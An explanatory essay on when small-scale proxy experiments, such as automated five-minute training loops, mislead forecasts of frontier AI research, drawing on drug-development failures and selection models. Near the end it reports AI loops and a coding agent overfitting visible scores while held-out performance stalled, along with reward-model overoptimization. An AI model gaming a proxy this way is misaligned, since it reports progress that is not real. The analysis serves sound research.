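# When small-scale proxy tasks mislead forecasts of automated frontier AI research

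## What a small-scale proxy is and how it becomes a forecast

In machine learning, a proxy task is a cheap experiment that researchers use in place of one too expensive to run often. For example, they usually test a new training method on a small language model before trying it on a very large one. In 2026 AI systems began running hundreds of such experiments with little human direction, and the results now bear on forecasts of how fast AI research will speed up once machines do most of it. Forecasters who use these results treat a gain on a small model as a sign, or even a measure, of a gain at frontier scale, the scale of the largest current training runs. This inference depends on several separate assumptions, which are easier to understand with some background on how language models learn.

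### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A small research model has a few million parameters, and a large commercial one has many billions. In pretraining, the first main stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. Developers then use post-training to teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

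Loss measures how bad the model's guesses are, so lower is better. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 1 bit; at a probability of one quarter, it is 2 bits. Researchers average this over text that the model did not see in training and call the result validation loss.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Before training starts, researchers also choose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. To test a new method, a researcher trains one model with it and another with the existing recipe, called the baseline, and compares their losses. If nobody chose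 the baseline's hyperparameters with care, almost any change can look like progress.

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022. With p for parameters and d for tokens of training data, and with the letters changed for simplicity, it reads:

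L(p, d) = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/p^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/d^b is the extra loss from having finite data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses. The exponents a and b set how quickly the two extra losses shrink as parameters and data increase.

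If both exponents are 0.3, ten times the parameters halves the second term and ten times the data halves the third. Compute depends on parameters times data, so halving the loss above E takes a hundred times the compute. In general, if a developer splits each compute budget C in the best way between parameters and data, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is C^(−0.15) in this example.

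Small models are attractive because they take much less compute to train. When data grows in step with parameters, training compute rises with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training.

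### Compute-equivalent gain

When a new method lowers the loss by 0.02 bits, it is hard to tell how large an improvement that is, so researchers often convert it into compute. If the baseline needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new method needs 10^20, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A developer can use the new method to match the baseline with half the compute, or use the full compute budget to get the model that the baseline would have produced with twice as much.

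In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, calls this factor the compute efficiency gain and multiplies it by the actual training compute to get "effective compute". This lets forecasters express better methods and more chips in one unit, but it also makes it easy to forget that the gain was measured at a particular scale. Epoch AI's simplest diagram shows a better method as a parallel shift of the line that relates compute to capability. This assumes that the factor is the same at every scale, which Epoch AI questions later in the essay. In the scaling law, a method that lowers A and one that raises the exponent a can give the same loss at one small model size but different losses at larger sizes.

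### The automated research loop

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and evaluates experiments with little human direction. The best-known simple version is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a public code repository built around a small language model that trains on one GPU. A human writes a page of instructions. A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) then does the following:

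1. It edits the one file it may change, which contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It reads a single score, the validation loss expressed in bits per byte of text. Counting by bytes keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes how the model cuts text into tokens.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved, discards it if not, and starts again.

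The data preparation and scoring code are in another file that the agent must not change. The setup allows about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 in a night. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) uses "autoresearch" for any loop in which a language model proposes a change, runs it, observes the outcome and decides whether to keep it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) points out that human researchers work in much the same way, changing code, launching experiments, reading the results and choosing what to do next.

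A loop like this needs many tries and quick results, and small models make both possible. Most edits fail, which hardly matters when each try takes five minutes. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), each trial is a complete post-training run on a model with 30 billion parameters, so the system has to make progress with far fewer attempts.

The two ends differ enormously in cost. The H100, the Nvidia chip on which Karpathy tested the code, rented for $2.35 an hour on one-year contracts in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that price, a five-minute run costs about 20 cents and a night of runs about $20, excluding the cost of the agent. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though the estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI. That many H100-hours would be enough for almost 3 billion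 five-minute runs.

The gap is larger still when measured in FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year, so newer unpublished runs are probably larger. A five-minute run on one H100 uses at most 10^17 FLOP if the chip runs at 15 to 35% of its peak speed, the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes for pretraining. A finding from such a run has to hold across nearly ten orders of magnitude of compute to matter at the frontier.

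AI companies cover that distance in steps. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it bets on the large run. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy imagines automated researchers following the same procedure, with swarms of agents that tune small models, after which "you promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". A scaling ladder repeats the same comparison at several increasing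 compute budgets, and most of its cost comes from the largest ones.

### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is the degree to which an experiment supports its conclusion about the setting in which it took place. In the loop, that conclusion is that a particular edit lowered the loss of this model, on this chip, in five minutes. One threat to internal validity is chance. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs of identical code can finish with slightly different losses, and an agent that keeps every improvement over a hundred tries will keep some edits that scored better only by chance. A researcher can easily check for this by repeating the run.

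External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which it was found. Repeating an experiment at the same scale makes the result more certain at that scale but does not increase its external validity. A thousand repeats of a five-minute run, for example, would not show whether the result holds for longer runs.

The fixed time limit in Karpathy's design helps with the first kind of validity but somewhat weakens the second. Karpathy notes that the limit makes experiments directly comparable whatever the agent changes, and that the loop will find the best model for the user's own machine within that time. But a fixed time on a given chip is roughly a fixed amount of compute, so a larger model trains on fewer tokens. The score therefore depends on both how much a model learns from each token and how many tokens it can process in five minutes, and an agent can improve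 it through either. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), for example, an agent under a five-minute limit concluded that enlarging the main body of the model no longer helped, and shrank it so that a version with an added memory component could train in time. That choice was sensible under the agent's time limit, but may not be for a company with months of training time and a hundred thousand chips.

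### From a score to a forecast

To get from a better score in the loop to faster progress at the frontier, five things have to be true.

1. The candidate really wins on the proxy, against a fair baseline and by more than chance.
2. Its settings carry over. The learning rate that suits a small model may ruin a large one, so someone needs a rule for adjusting the hyperparameters or the budget to tune them again.
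3. Its gain survives more compute. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", a remark that Epoch AI cites as a reason why research needs so much experimental compute.
4. The score matches what users value. People pay for working code and correct answers, and a lower loss on held-out text is at best a stand-in for those.
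5. Many such wins add up. Two edits that cure the same weakness are worth little more than one, and even a pile of real gains speeds up the frontier only if the company can afford to confirm and combine them at larger scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop finds 30 edits, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.02. If all of them hold at the target scale (the size at which the result is meant to apply) and their gains multiply fully, the total gain is 1.81. If half hold and the other half do nothing, the total gain is 1.35. If the other half are slightly harmful, each multiplying the total by 0.98, the total gain is about 0.99, which is no improvement. So a forecaster needs to know how often small-scale wins fail and whether the failures are harmless. Testing each edit at larger scale would catch the bad ones, but it would use some of the compute that small models were meant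 to save.

The chain also starts with ideas that win on the proxy, so it misses ideas that lose there but would have won at scale. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers) and training models to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. A loop that keeps or discards ideas based on a five-minute score would have discarded both. Such mistakes are hard to count because they don't appear in the log of successes.

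### Judging an idea and judging a researcher

People use the same small experiments to judge whether an idea, such as a change to the training code, will still help in a large run, and to judge whether an AI system can do the work that people at a frontier company do. They do not always keep these two purposes apart. *AutoTrainess* (2026) lists benchmarks built for the second purpose, including MLAgentBench, which tests whether agents can carry out machine learning experiments, and PostTrainBench, in which they run post-training from start to finish. In another test, agents reimplement known speed improvements to a GPT-2-sized model. Humans had already found those improvements, so the test is meant to measure only the agents' skill.

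An agent's research skill and the usefulness of its edits at larger scale are only loosely related. An agent might read its logs well, form good hypotheses and fix its own bugs, yet spend the night on edits that don't help once training runs longer than five minutes. Blind search can also find a setting that works at every scale. Some critics told Karpathy that *autoresearch* mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search over model designs and settings automatically, often by random variation. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. As Kahn recounts it, this dispute is about how capable the researcher is, which has no bearing on whether a given edit helps a large model.

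The two questions also need different evidence. To check whether an idea works at larger scale, someone trains a larger model with and without it. To check whether an AI system's research skill carries over, someone has to compare several systems and see whether those that do best on the small task also do best at frontier research, where each trial is expensive, feedback is slow and the training code is orders of magnitude longer than the 630 lines in Karpathy's experiment. A forecast of automated AI research needs both answers, because even a capable AI researcher will pick the wrong ideas if its proxy is misleading, and a reliable proxy is of limited use to an agent that cannot work without a new result every five minutes.

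## What drug development shows about cheap tests that fail to predict

Drug companies relied on imperfect proxies long before AI companies did. Before giving a new compound to people, a company usually tests it on animals, mostly mice and rats, to see whether it works and is safe. If the results look good, clinical trials begin. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II looks for early signs of benefit, and phase III tests the drug on large numbers of patients. Phase III is usually a randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or the usual treatment. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether to approve the drug. The animal study is the proxy task, and benefit to patients is the target. Researchers have both results for many therapies, so they can compare them.

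### How many therapies get from animals to approval

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest recent count of how far treatments tested in animals progressed toward human use. It draws on 122 systematic reviews, found by searching three databases, that cover 54 diseases and 367 interventions, both drugs and other treatments. For each intervention, the team looked for the first animal study, the first human study of any kind, the first RCT, and approval by the FDA or a recommendation in British or Swiss guidelines.

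A recent therapy may not have had time to reach patients, so the main results cover only the 281 therapies with at least ten years since the first animal study:

| Disease area | Therapies | Any human study | RCT | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory system, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
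| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

More than half of the therapies were for circulatory diseases, and almost none of those succeeded. Without them, the approval rate would be roughly one in ten. The 20% rate for cancer is based on only three approved therapies. Ineichen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may also be too favorable, because researchers are more likely to review translation in fields where some therapies have already reached patients.

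The rate also depends on what counts as success. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed up 1,257 studies of acute injuries in small animals and found that 20% had led to a clinical trial. Among 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, regulators had approved three as the first of their kind for the injury tested in animals, and another 29 for some other condition. Counting those 29 as successes would raise the rate from 4% to 39%.

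### How 5% approval can stand beside 86% concordance

Ineichen and colleagues also report an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems hard to square with 5% approval. This figure covers 62 therapies, each with at least five published animal studies. Results were positive in 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the RCTs. For each therapy, the team compared the share of positive clinical studies with the share of positive animal studies, and then pooled these ratios across therapies. The result was 0.86. (Their methods section describes the ratio the other way up, but only clinical over animal fits the numbers.)

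This ratio is not the share of therapies that worked in both animals and people, although EARA, a group that advocates animal research, wrote that 86% "led to similar results in humans". A high ratio doesn't require the two sets of results to agree. Suppose drug A succeeds in 80% of its animal studies and 40% of its human studies, while drug B succeeds in 40% of its animal studies and 80% of its human studies. The ratios are 0.5 and 2. A meta-analysis normally averages ratios on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1, apparently perfect concordance, if the drugs have equal weight. Yet anyone who used the animal results to choose between the drugs would have chosen the one that did worse in people. To make that choice, a company needs animal scores that correlate with usefulness in people, which is how Scannell and his co-authors judge drug screens.

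Concordance also measures agreement between single studies, and a therapy has to get through much more than that to be approved. Many early clinical studies are small and have no control group, so they can be wrong in the same direction as the animal studies. Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if its authors did, on any outcome, but regulators want a benefit large enough to matter and harms that patients can accept. Melatonin and stem cells for stroke, for example, looked promising in animals and in early trials but have not become standard treatments. The breakdown by disease shows how little the two measures are related. Circulatory diseases had a ratio of 0.88 and 1% approval, and cancer had a ratio of 0.66 and 20% approval, though the cancer ratio comes from only three therapies.

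Ineichen and colleagues think the low approval rate is most likely due to weak design in both animal studies and early trials. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, points to the many therapies that reach RCTs but not approval. Trials are expensive, and a newer treatment can overtake a promising one, so some of these therapies may have been dropped for reasons unrelated to the animal studies.

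Both figures also leave out candidates that never reached a human study. Half of the 281 therapies never did, and candidates that do badly in animals rarely go further. Researchers can therefore estimate how often a good animal result held up in people, but not how often a bad one led a company to drop a treatment that would have worked. Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, found that published success rates ranged from 0 to 100% across 121 sources, partly because researchers define success differently. In one older dataset, the rate ranges from 68% to 79% depending on the measure.

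### The stroke record

In an ischemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery and part of the brain dies. Neuroprotective drugs are meant to keep brain cells alive until blood flow returns, and they work very well in rats. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) counts about 500 treatment strategies that reportedly helped animals. Only aspirin and very early use of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, had proved effective in patients.

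Most of the animal evidence was incomplete by the standards that STAIR, a group of academics and companies, set for such studies in 1999. *Oxidative Stress and the Use of Antioxidants in Stroke* states that, of 550 drugs reported to be effective, five had evidence that fully met those standards.

One promising candidate, NXY-059, traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage cells. Van der Worp and colleagues note that researchers had reported substantial benefit in a range of animal studies. The first large trial in patients, SAINT I, was positive too. SAINT II then enrolled 3,306 patients within six hours of their strokes and found no improvement in disability or neurological damage after 90 days. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* points out that free radicals may still matter in stroke, because the trial tested only one molecule, at one dose and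 time, in one group of patients. Even so, neither the animal studies nor SAINT I predicted the result of SAINT II.

The same decline appears across many drugs. Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues, whose work Ineichen and colleagues summarize, compared 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 phase III trials of 37 stroke treatments. The benefit shrank from animal studies to early trials, and again in phase III. They blamed a lack of rigor in the animal studies, different outcome measures, and too few subjects in both the animal studies and early trials.

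But some of these failures are weak evidence about animal models, because nobody used the models to choose the drugs. Of 1,026 candidate stroke treatments, 114 reached patients, according to *The 1027th target candidate in stroke*. Those 114 were not necessarily the ones that had worked best in animals, and doctors tried 42% of them before anyone had reported the animal results. Looking across diseases, Ineichen and colleagues found 49 therapies whose first recorded animal experiment came after the first clinical trial.

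### Why good animal results fail to carry over

Laboratory animals are usually young and healthy, while stroke patients are usually old and often have high blood pressure or diabetes. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal research?*, note that many experimental stroke treatments work less well in people with high blood pressure. Osteoarthritis studies have the same problem, because the animals tend to be young and of normal weight, while the patients in trials are mainly older people with obesity.

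Experimenters can also treat an animal much sooner than a doctor can treat a patient. Tirilazad, another stroke drug, worked in animals that received it within 10 minutes of a stroke. It failed in clinical trials, where patients could receive it up to a more realistic five hours after a stroke. Ineichen and colleagues report that in studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. The animal result may be correct for treatment within ten minutes, but few patients reach a hospital that quickly.

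Other problems make the animal result itself unreliable. If an experimenter chooses which rats get the drug, the healthier ones may end up in the treated group. Randomization prevents this. Someone who knows which rats were treated can also let their hopes bias how they measure the outcome, which blinding prevents. Van der Worp and colleagues report that only 32% of 290 animal studies in emergency medicine mentioned randomization and 11% mentioned blinded assessment, and that the odds of a positive result were more than three times as high in studies that did not report these precautions. The size of the effect in stroke research is less clear. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga say that unblinded studies overstated benefits by 13%, but van der Worp and colleagues describe an analysis of 15,635 animals in which neither randomization nor blinded assessment had a significant effect.

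Small samples also make animal studies less reliable. A typical study has about ten animals per group, according to *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, by Huang, Pawel and colleagues. A study that small can easily miss a real benefit, and those that do find a statistically significant one tend to exaggerate it. Relying on an exaggerated estimate can make the human trial that follows too small. In Huang and colleagues' example, amino acid supplements in pregnancy lowered blood pressure by about 24 mmHg in animals and 4 mmHg in people. A trial needs 107 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the human effect. The required number falls with the square of the expected effect, so planners who expected the animal effect would have enrolled about a thirtieth as many people and probably found nothing.

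Researchers are also less likely to publish studies in which a treatment had no effect. Van der Worp and colleagues estimate that this publication bias may account for a third or more of the benefit reported in reviews of animal stroke studies. If the reviews report that a treatment shrinks infarcts by 30%, the real figure might be 20%.

Finally, even a good experiment can mislead because rats and people differ biologically. In most animal studies, researchers block an artery, reopen it, and then give the drug to stop the infarct from growing further. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* raises the question of how much infarcts in patients still grow once blood flow returns. If they hardly grow, the drug has little left to prevent. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga regard species differences as the one problem that better experiments can't solve.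 They cite TGN1412, an experimental drug that caused multiple organ failure in all six volunteers at a dose 500 times smaller than the one found safe in animals.

### The 2026 dispute over what causes the failures

Researchers still dispute how much of the failure rate is due to animal models. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected figures from 32 publications on drugs that entered clinical trials from 1963 onward. ("NAMs" are new approach methodologies, such as human tissue grown in the laboratory and computer models.) The average share of drugs that never reached the market was about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. On average, 77% of failures had what the team calls biological reasons, mostly poor efficacy or safety. The other failures had commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. The team concludes that current preclinical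 testing does not predict well enough. Several team members work for organizations that oppose animal experiments or companies that develop alternatives, though the team registered its methods in advance and two reviewers extracted the data independently.

In a letter to the journal, Dr. Groenen objected that the 77% shows where drugs failed but not why. A drug can fail for lack of efficacy because the mouse results were misleading, or because the company chose the wrong target, dose or patients. Groenen also argued that the failure rate can stay flat even if testing improves, because companies move on to harder diseases and regulators raise their standards. For example, the share of failures due to poor pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears a drug) fell from about 40% to under 10% between 1991 and 2000, which Groenen interprets to mean that drugs failed for other reasons instead.

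Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of evidence*, replied that they had never called animal models the root cause and had not measured how well any particular test predicts. They added that Groenen's sources don't show that bad decisions cause most efficacy failures either. Sueur (2026) makes the best argument on their side in *The 5% Problem*. A drug normally has to look safe and effective in animals before people receive it, so if it then proves ineffective or toxic in people, the animal results were misleading, whatever else went wrong.

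Groenen is right that the 77% figure can't settle the question, because "lack of efficacy" would count as a biological reason under either explanation, and nobody has sorted the failures by underlying cause. But this doesn't show that the animal models are reliable, since a test that passes drugs aimed at the wrong target is still a poor guide to which drugs will help patients.

More rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects, and Sueur also argues from this that better experiments won't fix the problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller effect in animals can be closer to the effect in people. Ineichen and colleagues report that one cancer-killing virus shrank tumors in 80 to 100% of cases in animals but 0 to 24% in people, and that the more rigorous studies found smaller effects.

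### What carries over to machine learning

Most of these causes have counterparts in small-scale AI experiments. A small model that trains for five minutes is a bit like a young, healthy rat treated within ten minutes, because a change that helps the small model may do nothing for a large model weeks into training. A researcher who tunes a new method more carefully than the baseline biases the comparison, even though a computer calculates the loss. Testing each change with a single run gives low statistical power, and reporting only the changes that helped is publication bias.

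*New approach methodologies in neurotherapeutics development* distinguishes screening from prediction. A test can be good at sorting thousands of compounds for further study but bad at predicting what one of them will do in a patient. Similarly, a five-minute training run might be good at filtering hundreds of edits but bad at predicting how much any one of them will help at frontier scale.

Machine learning researchers can fix several of these problems far more easily. They can repeat a small run with little compute, and an automated researcher can log every failure. Giving patients drugs that failed in animals would usually be unethical, but an AI company can take a random sample of edits that failed on the small model and try them on a larger one. This would require only compute, and would show how often the small-model test screens out good ideas.

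The biggest difference between AI research and drug development is that model size is continuous, while no series of animals gradually changes from mouse to human. AI researchers can therefore use a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large models, to see whether a gain grows or shrinks with size. They can also train the same large model with and without a change, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

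Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga describe a problem they call the "extrapolator's circle". To know whether an animal is similar enough to a human to be a good model, you need to know how the human body works, and then you may not need the animal. AI researchers can reduce this problem by testing at intermediate model sizes, which provides evidence about the trend before anyone pays for the largest run. But the last step up to frontier scale is still an extrapolation, and few companies would repeat a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars to test one change. Some methods, such as training a model to reason at length, may also need abilities that small models lack, which is the closest thing in AI to a species difference.

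Drug development is a good source of things to check, but we can't use it to estimate what share of small-scale AI findings will fail. The 5% figure depends on safety rules, commercial decisions and how many of the therapies happened to be for stroke, so it gives forecasters no more reason to assume that 5% of small-scale gains survive at frontier scale than to assume that 50% do.

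## How much a weak proxy costs when many ideas are tested

A drug company with a poor animal model can try to compensate by testing more compounds. An AI company with a poor proxy can likewise test more ideas using five-minute training runs, at much lower cost. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used decision theory to work out when this strategy is worthwhile, and found that making the test slightly better often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. They expect the result to hold beyond drug research, in many searches where good candidates are rare and a series of tests narrows a large set down to a few.

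### The selection model

In the model, each candidate has a true value and a proxy score, and only candidates with high proxy scores advance. For a drug, the true value is how useful it is to patients. For a change to training code, it could be the compute-equivalent gain at frontier scale. Predictive validity, r, is the correlation between true value and proxy score across all candidates. If r is 1, the proxy ranks candidates perfectly, and if r is 0, selecting by proxy score is no better than selecting at random.

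The simplest case is easy to solve. Suppose true values and proxy scores are jointly normal (both follow a bell curve), each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

true value = r × proxy score + √(1 − r²) × e

Here e is the part of the true value that the proxy misses, another standard normal number that is independent of the proxy score. Now test N candidates and advance the one with the best score. Choosing by proxy score does nothing to e, so e still averages zero for the winner, and:

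expected true value of the winner = r × m(N)

m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. It grows slowly because a bell curve has so few extreme values, and each tenfold increase in N adds less than the one before. The expected true value of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is:

| Predictive validity | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas | 10,000 ideas |
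|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| r = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| r = 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| r = 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

A lab that tests 100 ideas at r = 0.8 does slightly better than one that tests 10,000 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.2, a lab would need to test around 10^23 ideas to match the first.

### The chance that the winner is good enough

Scannell and Bosley's strongest claim is that raising r by 0.1 can matter more than testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. This claim is about positive predictive value, the chance that a candidate that passes the test really is good. A drug company cares more about this than about the average, since even a drug that narrowly misses approval is worth little.

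*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one compound in 1,000 is good enough to work in people. If a company selects the top one in 10,000 by proxy score, raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that its choice is good, from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement at r = 0.4, it would have to test about 40 times as many compounds. In the simple model, the same rise in r moves the winner's average true value only from 1.54 to 1.93 standard deviations above the mean. But the threshold for a one-in-1,000 compound is 3.09, far above both averages, so even a modest shift in the average puts many more winners over it.

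The proxy's accuracy matters less when good candidates are common. Scannell and Bosley show that if about 30% of candidates are good, most of those selected will be good even at r = 0.4.

The number of extra candidates that would match a rise of 0.1 also depends on the starting point. In the simple model with 1,000 candidates, going from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only about as much as testing four times as many. With 10,000 candidates, going from 0.3 to 0.4 helps roughly as much as testing 400 times as many. So the labs with the worst proxies have the most to gain from improving them and the least to gain from running them faster.

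### Hundreds of dyes against ten million compounds

Scannell and colleagues' main historical example is antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on bacterial cultures and on infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected mice from streptococcus. It did nothing to bacteria in a dish because the body has to convert it into its active form. Further work on the dye led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug.

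By 1995 the industry had switched to target-based screens. Researchers picked a protein that bacteria need to survive and tested libraries of compounds against the isolated protein. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns with up to 500,000 compounds each, and got five leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into clinical trials. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens, using libraries that held about ten million compounds in all, and found no credible candidate.

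Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds at r = 0.8 is more likely to work in people than the best of ten million at r = 0.2. In the simple model, the expected values of these two compounds are about 2.2 and 1.1. They think r fell because a compound that blocks an isolated protein often can't get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumps it out again, while a compound that cured a mouse had already overcome both problems.

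Nobody measured either value of r, so the calculation shows only that a fall in predictive validity could explain the record. Another possible explanation is that the modern libraries contained many compounds of a type unlikely to make good antibacterials, though Domagk's choice of chemicals was narrow too. The later screens also looked for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, but Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found plenty of such drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods Domagk would have recognized. Prontosil was also chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and small screens that found nothing are easy to forget. Companies have since returned to testing on live bacteria, now at very high throughput, so they may no longer have to choose between quality and quantity.

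Scannell and Bosley suspect that something similar happened across the whole drug industry. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, while chemists became able to make and test far more compounds. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the best disease models led to good drugs and were then no longer needed, which left researchers with diseases whose models predict badly. In Drug Target Review, Scannell and Raminderpal Singh call poor models "false positive-generating devices" and argue that some early AI drug companies merely ran such models faster.

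### The winner's curse

The top-scoring idea's proxy score overstates its true value, and the gap grows as more ideas are tested. At r = 0.5, the best-scoring of 10,000 ideas has an expected score of 3.85 but an expected true value of 1.93. This effect, called the winner's curse, arises because the top-scoring idea is usually both good and helped by error in the proxy. A forecaster who knows r can correct for it by multiplying the score by r. In this example, a forecaster who takes a research loop's logged scores at face value will expect twice as much progress.

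Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. They also scored the results on 600 questions the loop never used. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when it selected on 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it selected on 256. In one set of runs that started from a good instruction, loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

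These errors came from having too few questions. Such noise lowers r, and so does a proxy that measures the wrong thing. A standard formula separates the two effects. In it, r equals the correlation between a noise-free version of the proxy and true value, times the square root of the correlation between repeated measurements. If the noise-free correlation is 0.6 and two runs of the same edits correlate at 0.5, r is 0.42. Averaging four runs of each edit raises r to 0.54, but no number of runs will raise it above 0.6.

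### Good ideas that never advance

A lab that selects ideas with a weak proxy also discards good ones. If it keeps the top tenth of ideas by proxy score, it loses about 44% of the ideas that are truly in the top tenth when r = 0.8, and about two thirds when r = 0.5. A stricter cutoff makes each remaining idea more likely to be good but discards even more good ideas.

A lab with thousands of interchangeable small improvements can tolerate this loss, since it only needs some of them. The loss matters more if most of the value is in a few exceptional ideas. In the model, the proxy discards ideas by chance, but a real proxy can reject a whole class of them every time. For example, a five-minute run would reject methods that only work on large models.

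### How a search can wear out its proxy

So far we have treated r as a fixed property of the proxy, which makes sense when a company screens a library of existing compounds. But an automated researcher reads each score and designs the next candidate to beat it. If it finds a quirk that raises the score without adding true value, it will produce more candidates with that quirk, and r will be lower among them than among the ideas it started with.

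In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent had to find a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. It could see each method's error on six models but not on a seventh. Over 34 attempts, the agent cut the error on the six models from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00. Almost none of the apparent progress carried over to the hidden model, though one model is not much evidence.

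This kind of failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several forms. In the regressional form, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, which produces the winner's curse. In the extremal form, hard optimization leads to candidates unlike any on which the correlation was observed. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the ordinary data shows no sign of it.

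In the simple model, the winner's true value keeps rising with N, though slowly. With over-optimization, true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this in reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an answer and then serve as a proxy for those people in training. The study used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization moved the language model further from its starting point.

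This doesn't happen with every imperfect proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks candidates perfectly, so searching harder does no damage. The danger comes from errors that favor the kind of candidate the search is producing.

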